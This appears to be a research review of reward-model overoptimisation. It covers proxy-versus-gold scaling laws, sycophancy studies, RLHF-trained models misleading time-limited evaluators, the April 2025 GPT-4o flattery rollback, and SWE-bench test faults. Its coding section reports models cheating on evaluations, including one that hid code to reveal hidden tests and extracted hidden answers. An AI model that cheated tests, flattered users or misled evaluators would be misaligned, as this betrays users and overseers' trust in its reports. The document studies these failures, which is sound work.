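To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. In this setting, a larger policy mostly raised the starting score, whereas a better reward signal extended the useful part of training. Two policies are weak evidence for a trend, though, and both are small by present standards.

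The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance from the initial policy. It stopped the policy at a shorter distance, much as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### More comparisons and fresh comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than random guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data made little difference. Training on 2,000 comparisons once gave a loss of 0.686, and training on them four times gave 0.684. Training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the improvement.

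In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a formula for how the peak gold score grows with the number of comparisons, M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. This peak grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxies, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish between the two, although the square root fit the larger proxies better.

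Aouad and colleagues' theoretical argument for the law is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many normally distributed values grows only as the square root of the logarithm. Taken literally, this means that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The argument also implies that the KL distance should grow in proportion to log M, and that going further risks overoptimisation. However, the researchers selected or reweighted responses from an existing model rather than training a policy.

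Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's current responses during training and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues applied their law to this case, assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances d add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds would then raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 in a single round. Covering the same distance would give 2.30 in two rounds and 3.24 in four, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.94.

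*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in simulations with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. These diminishing returns are consistent with the logarithmic formula but don't confirm it, because the formula assumes that its constants stay fixed while the reward models improve.

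### Preference training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) can lead to overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset, and used the model's share of wins in place of the gold score.

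As the models moved further from their starting points, their win rates rose and then fell. The runs with the loosest KL constraints did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then deteriorated. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

That result does not necessarily contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters. DPO's reward is β times the logarithm of how much likelier a response has become, so one network is both the policy and the reward model. Enlarging it changes both, and Rafailov and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the two effects.

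The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but do not show which formula is better.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to comparisons that constrain the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss requires only that the policy favour A and B equally relative to the starting model. A policy that gives each of them half the time satisfies this, and so does one that almost always gives C, which was never compared with anything. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so most responses, like C, are never compared.

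The decline did not appear in the training statistics. Among models of the same size, the implied reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had no discernible relation to the win rate.

### Combining several reward models

If different reward models make different errors, a response that exploits one of them should score badly on another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

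Each ensemble had five reward models, and how their scores were combined mattered. Suppose four models score a response at 2 and the fifth scores it at −3. The mean is 1, so averaging would rank this response above one that all five score at 0.8. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, −3. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance here is 4, so a weight of one half gives −1. Both rules would rank the second response higher, because its score stays at 0.8 when all five models agree.

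In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation under the two cautious rules. Taking the mean did not prevent it when labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with single reward models of 44 million parameters. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score.

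All five members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in random choices during fine-tuning. To examine how much diversity this provides, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 summaries more than half the time. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both did better than single reward models.

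Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. In these cases all five reward models in the ensemble made similar errors, so taking the lowest of their scores still gave too high a reward.

Coste and colleagues were much more optimistic than Eisenstein and colleagues, and the source of the labels may explain part of the difference. Coste's group used the same gold model to label the data and score the results, so if it overrated formulaic answers, those answers counted as good. Eisenstein's group trained on human or human-annotated data and read the outputs, so they could see such a fault.

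### Labelling the responses that training will favour

Envelope sampling, the method of Dandapanthula and colleagues, addresses shared errors by asking experts about responses that training might make common. In a test of the method, a small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and an LLM judge scored them for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Only 1.6% of the untrained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs.

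Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge's instructions using just eight labelled notes and then trained the model against the corrected judge for 128 updates.

| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Completeness scores rose in both training runs. Envelope sampling prevented nearly all the damage, although the model's quality score barely improved. The quality scores came from another language model because physicians could not review thousands of notes.

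In the sycophancy test, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief. It gave the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary samples, the rate was still above 33%, while the same number on envelope samples brought it down to 2.1%. The model had only two possible answers, so Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the effect of optimisation exactly instead of training the model.

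### The gold model is not a person

None of these experiments measures how much the final judge's judgments differ from those of real people. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because the gold model's labels may differ from what people intend, and optimisation can exploit that difference too. Their curves show how quickly a small reward model's errors start to matter when a larger model's labels are treated as correct.

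The real decline could well begin earlier than the gold score shows. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models overrated responses chosen by another reward model with the same pretraining. Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared errors that would not show up in the gold score. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different model families, which makes shared errors less likely but still involves no human judges.

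The riddle about holes and water shows what the gold score can miss. Among 30,000 responses, the one with the highest proxy score called a pothole "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model gave this response 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the pothole was the better answer by the experiment's definition of the target.

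## Human approval and the quality of answers

Human approval is still a proxy when people replace the gold model. Raters often work quickly and without sources, and they approve of answers that look right, whereas developers want answers that are true and useful to the person who asked. Much of the evidence on this gap comes from three studies from 2023 and 2024. Their models are now several generations old, and later work has cast doubt on some of their findings.

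### Longer answers

Models tend to write longer answers after RLHF, which is not necessarily a fault, since longer answers may contain more information. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic preferences between replies in a conversation (RLCD).

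Researchers sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each bin. Suppose short answers average 1 point and long ones 2. If training increases the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8 entirely because of length, even though neither the short answers nor the long ones have improved.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. For WebGPT, L was 156 tokens, so a response of 156 tokens earned 1 and a response of 78 tokens earned 0.5, regardless of content. The win rates below are against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by language models.

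| Comparisons | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A simple preference for long answers among the judges doesn't explain the WebGPT results. The policy trained on the formula wrote only 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the one trained on the learned reward. Sampling eight responses from the original model and keeping the longest gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of just 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write longer answers. On Stack Exchange, keeping the longest of eight did work, with a win rate of 57%. The experiment does show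 that the learned reward models added little beyond what a token count could supply. The judges were all language models, which may have length biases of their own.

Human preferences only partly explain the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Raters in WebGPT had a slight bias, preferring the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. Yet when the reward model trained on those pairs scored eight responses to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Most comparisons were hard for the model to learn. Its confident predictions came largely from a small number of easy pairs in which the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it also tended to favor the longer answer.

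Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation with length, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Balancing worked much better on Stack Exchange, where the resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat the standard RLHF policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing left most of the correlation in place.

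### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least.

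To see whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. The data therefore reward both agreement and truth, which becomes a problem when a response cannot have both.

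Sharma and colleagues set up that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access chose between a response that corrected the misconception, with an explanation, and one that endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model (another name for a reward model) used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher in 45% of the hardest cases. It scored the endorsement higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. That figure is less bad than it sounds because the endorsement was the best of 4,096 samples according to a similar preference model, while the correction was just a flat contradiction.

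Optimising against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses made it less common for answers to change to suit the user or repeat the user's errors. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeated errors became more common, as did feedback slanted towards the user's tastes. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

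*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced this through training using 13 open checkpoints from five model families. Base models, which have had only pretraining, largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every later checkpoint did. Post-training therefore seems to introduce this behaviour, but preference rewards may not be the only cause, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning.

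A single sycophancy score can hide differences between kinds of sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the responses identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activations separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onward. A remedy might suppress one kind and leave the others. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature but no evaluation of how people perceive it. In these tests, a model that changes its answer under pressure counts as sycophantic even if users would not call it fawning.

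### Approval under a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether RLHF makes people worse at spotting errors, which neither of the 2023 papers did. It used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests.

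For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained two policies, one against a reward model built from general chat preferences and the other against a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

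| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong responses approved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Evaluators did not try less hard. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

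The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained policy's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and evaluators could easily find its error because the code was divided into clear parts.

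Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded correctness itself. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong responses rose much less. On the questions, the explanations were often unconvincing because this reward did not improve them, and many evaluators said they were unsure. The comparison is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, produced the misleading responses.

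Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that training had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. When they reran the original setup, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. It is unclear whether ordinary RLHF uses a reward this flawed.

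They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy learned so little, but may not by itself explain why it got worse in the original setup.

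Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's group defended the restriction as deliberate, on the grounds that hurried judges can't check a long text either. But Wen's paper did not mention it, and a judge who has three minutes with the passage still has more information than one who never sees it. The human measurements remain valid for the models that people evaluated, but they are weak evidence about RLHF in which the reward model receives the passage.

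The programming result has not been contradicted, but nobody has rerun that experiment. The experiment's code also truncated about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward model on the question task and did not repeat the human study.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users is an example from a deployed product, where feedback came from users' clicks instead of paid evaluators. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better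 use of memory, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The company called this an early assessment. It published no comparison with a model trained without the new reward, so it is unknown how much the clicks contributed. It also thought that memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

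The offline evaluations did not detect the problem, although they covered personality as well as mathematics, coding and chat. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update had added the same kind of feedback to the reward, so the trained model would tend to score well on it.

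Some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, a risk OpenAI had discussed for some time. The company had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' concerns, and it released the model.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model's behaviour had led the company to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

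OpenAI promised to add the missing sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The last change should help with flattery that users eventually tire of, but because long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, it would do less for users who remain satisfied while believing something false.

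### Errors that raters share

OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, so it had plenty of potential raters. Suppose each rater's score is the response's true quality plus two errors, one shared by all raters and one specific to that rater. Averaging over 100 raters reduces the typical effect of the individual errors from, say, 1 point to 0.1. A shared error of 0.5 points stays the same, so the average looks precise but is still off by about half a point.

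Voting can make matters worse. The table gives the chance that a majority picks the worse of two responses, if raters decide independently.

| Raters | Each is wrong 40% of the time | Each is wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Sharma and colleagues mention combining more people's preferences as a possible remedy for sycophancy. This would work for comparisons like those in the middle column, but optimisation can move responses into the right-hand column. On Wen and colleagues' questions, evaluators approved 41–47% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65–70% afterwards. If those averages applied to every wrong answer, a large enough panel would have rejected nearly all of them before training and approved nearly all of them after it. For programs, the rate only reached 47.9%, so a large panel would still have helped. A few gullible people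 were not responsible for the increases, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators on the two versions of the question task and for 90% on the programs.

### Better-informed and assisted raters

Several findings support the view that developers need better raters rather than more of them. People also supplied the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' passage questions, working in groups of three to five without a time limit. To estimate how much a perfect judge could add, Sharma and colleagues had one select from 4,096 responses by a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was still sycophantic about 25% of the time, compared with about 75% when Claude 2's preference model chose. That preference model chose more truthful responses when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthfulness, so it already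 had some of the ability it needed.

Better judgements help only if the reward reflects them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the task-specific reward model was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, but the policy trained with it still misled evaluators. A reward model without access to the passage cannot reproduce judgements that depended on reading it.

Even with skill and tools, the Python evaluators approved nearly half of the incorrect programs after RLHF. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' ability or give any of them an AI assistant, so the experiment does not measure the effect of more help on the errors. They list several forms of help, such as written critiques, generated tests and debates between models, but note that researchers had rarely tried these on subtle, misleading errors. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations.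 It had been almost perfect at identifying bad code from a model deliberately trained to produce it (an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is chance), but it did little better than chance on their own policy.

Giving raters more information also helps only if they err out of ignorance. Sharma's crowd workers were judging a misconception that somebody else held, and could probably have settled many cases with a reference book. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up on praise for their business plan may have nothing to look up, and may just enjoy the praise. OpenAI's expert testers could more easily notice the problem because they were judging the model's general behaviour, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the numbers.

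### Knowing the answer and giving another

One of Sharma and colleagues' tests helps show whether such failures come from the training signal or from limited capacity. They chose 15 famous poems and checked that each assistant could name the poet. Then they asked for an analysis of each poem while attributing it to someone else. The assistants frequently went along with the error, in one case treating John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath. Lack of knowledge cannot explain this. Yao and colleagues similarly found that when a user's objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Here the evidence favors the training signal explanation, since the models had the right answer and training had not taught them to keep to it.

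Capacity matters more in the passage experiment because Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens and the passages averaged about 5,000. No reward could have taught it to use all of a typical passage. Llama 3.1 could read the full text, but its accuracy stayed near chance until Chandna and colleagues gave the text to both the policy and the reward model. Because both received it together, the result does not separate the effects of a better reward signal from those of a better-informed policy.

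The judge's ability also limits the signal. Sharma and colleagues ranked a set of misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true, and Claude 2's preference model did worst on those with the highest probabilities. Instructing such a judge to give more weight to truth will not help much where it has the facts wrong.

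## Passing tests and usable software

A test suite avoids several weaknesses of human approval because its result depends on what the code does when run, not on how the code looks or how persuasively it is explained. But a software project needs more than correct output on chosen inputs. Its maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, want changes that fit the rest of the project and that others can later understand. Its users want useful software. Researchers have therefore compared test results with what maintainers accept, and the amount of code developers write with the amount of software people release and use.

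### Maintainers' decisions on patches that passed

In March 2026 METR published a comparison of test results and maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

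The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as usual, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave a reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, although some may have guessed from the style. The maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, which made the models' patches easier to accept.

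The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged into their code, and accepted only 68% of them. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad, since some reviewers are stricter than others. To allow for this, METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches passed the tests.

METR's published gaps imply that, averaged over the five models, patches passed the tests on about 57.6% of issues and would have been good enough to merge on about 22.7%, an unadjusted gap of 34.9 percentage points. Dividing the merge rate by 0.68 raises it to 33.4% and narrows the gap to 24.2 points. After this adjustment, maintainers would reject a little under half of the patches that pass.

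The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good patches from models as often as good patches from people. It also relies on a baseline from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in that baseline. A standard 95% interval for the baseline runs from about 54% to 80%. Across that range the adjusted gap would be between 16 and 29 points, so the gap is real but its size is too uncertain to state to a decimal place.

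METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as a success if maintainers thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores were again roughly half their test-based scores, so fussiness over final details does not explain the gap either.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

Some of the rejected patches passed the tests but failed to fix the issue or broke other code. A better test suite would catch many of these faults. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and ordinary tests don't check whether code is pleasant to maintain.

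The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not do what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the merge rate, but it made progress that the merge rate did not reflect. On many issues where its predecessor had failed the tests, its patches worked and maintainers rejected them only for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

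METR also estimated that the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference is not significant at the 5% level (standard error 5.5). Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls the evidence weak, and five models are too few to establish a trend.

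Each model had only one attempt, so the study does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR thinks better prompting and other elicitation could fix many of the quality problems. A model may write code that the maintainers dislike because it has never seen the project's style guide.

### Larger changes in demanding projects

METR's smaller study from 2025 found a much wider gap. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two mature projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, including four that had passed, and found that none was ready to merge.

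| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was informative about the first row but revealed almost nothing about the others, though the percentages come from only four patches and could easily change. METR estimated that the passing patches would need another 26 minutes of human work on average. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average, so a patch that nobody could merge as it stood might still have saved time. The 26-minute estimate is rough and comes from people who do not maintain the projects.

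The later study improved on this one by using real maintainers, more models and a human baseline, but its tasks were also different. The human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines in 2025 and about 17 in 2026. The 2025 review also counted missing tests and documentation against the agent. The change from "none" to "about half" therefore can't be taken as a year's progress.

### Faults in the tests

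A test suite can accept code that does not do the job, as tests of a median function can if they use only odd-length lists, or it can reject code that does. Accepting bad code makes models look better than they are on a benchmark, and reinforces that code when the tests are used as a reward. Rejecting good code makes models look worse than they are, and in training it discourages good solutions and may teach the model to guess what the test writer had in mind.

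In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six software engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description did not mention.

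One task is to fix an issue in a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tool needs to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue, so a correct fix with a differently named function fails immediately. Another task comes from a change that repaired three faults in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three faults, including two that the description omits.

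The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and any flawed tasks among the other 362 would raise that share. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed.

Such faults matter more as models improve. If 16 tasks in every 100 rejected nearly all correct solutions, they would account for about a quarter of the failures of a model that fails 60 tasks, but about four-fifths for a model that fails only 20. These faults also affect the comparison with maintainers, because METR assumed that any patch that failed the tests would fail review too. METR checked this assumption on 27 issues and found that the tests wrongly failed a valid patch on just one, but the sample was small and not random. If the tests reject good patches more often than that, the models' true merge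 rates are higher and the gap is narrower.

Some models passed even faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not require. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework used in the task. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of original fixes or task descriptions from memory. A pass on such tasks may show only that the answer was in the model's training data.

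The audit can't show how often the tests accept bad code, because OpenAI selected tasks that models failed. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, for both tests that accept bad code and tests that reject correct code. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

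Three of the four fault categories in that audit can lead tests to reject good code: overly strict tests, requirements missing from the prompt, and prompts that point the model in the wrong direction. The fourth is tests that check too little and so pass an incomplete fix. The engineers picked this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, while the agents picked it for 4.1%, about 30. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews, and it suggests that automatic audits may miss tests that would reward incomplete work. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

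OpenAI says many of these problems arise because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model isn't shown. Training tasks built from old pull requests (proposed changes to a project) would probably have the same faults.

### Passing by cheating

The faults described so far affect tests even when a model tries to pass them honestly, but a model may also cheat. In METR's 2025 study, the agent found the human solution on GitHub in several runs, and METR excluded those runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from projects' commit histories.

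In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated often enough to spoil the measurement. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

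The estimate depends on what one does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

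OpenAI had to review and approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model.

Time horizons are also shorter when people do the grading. In the METR study with maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon on SWE-bench Verified of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. No cheating was involved. Both figures are less stable than METR's usual ones because the benchmark has few long tasks.

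### From code to software in use

A patch can be merged without benefiting anyone. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. It matched each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers in a comparison group from the same period might have been using AI privately. The three kinds of tool had the following combined effect:

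| Measure | Level relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

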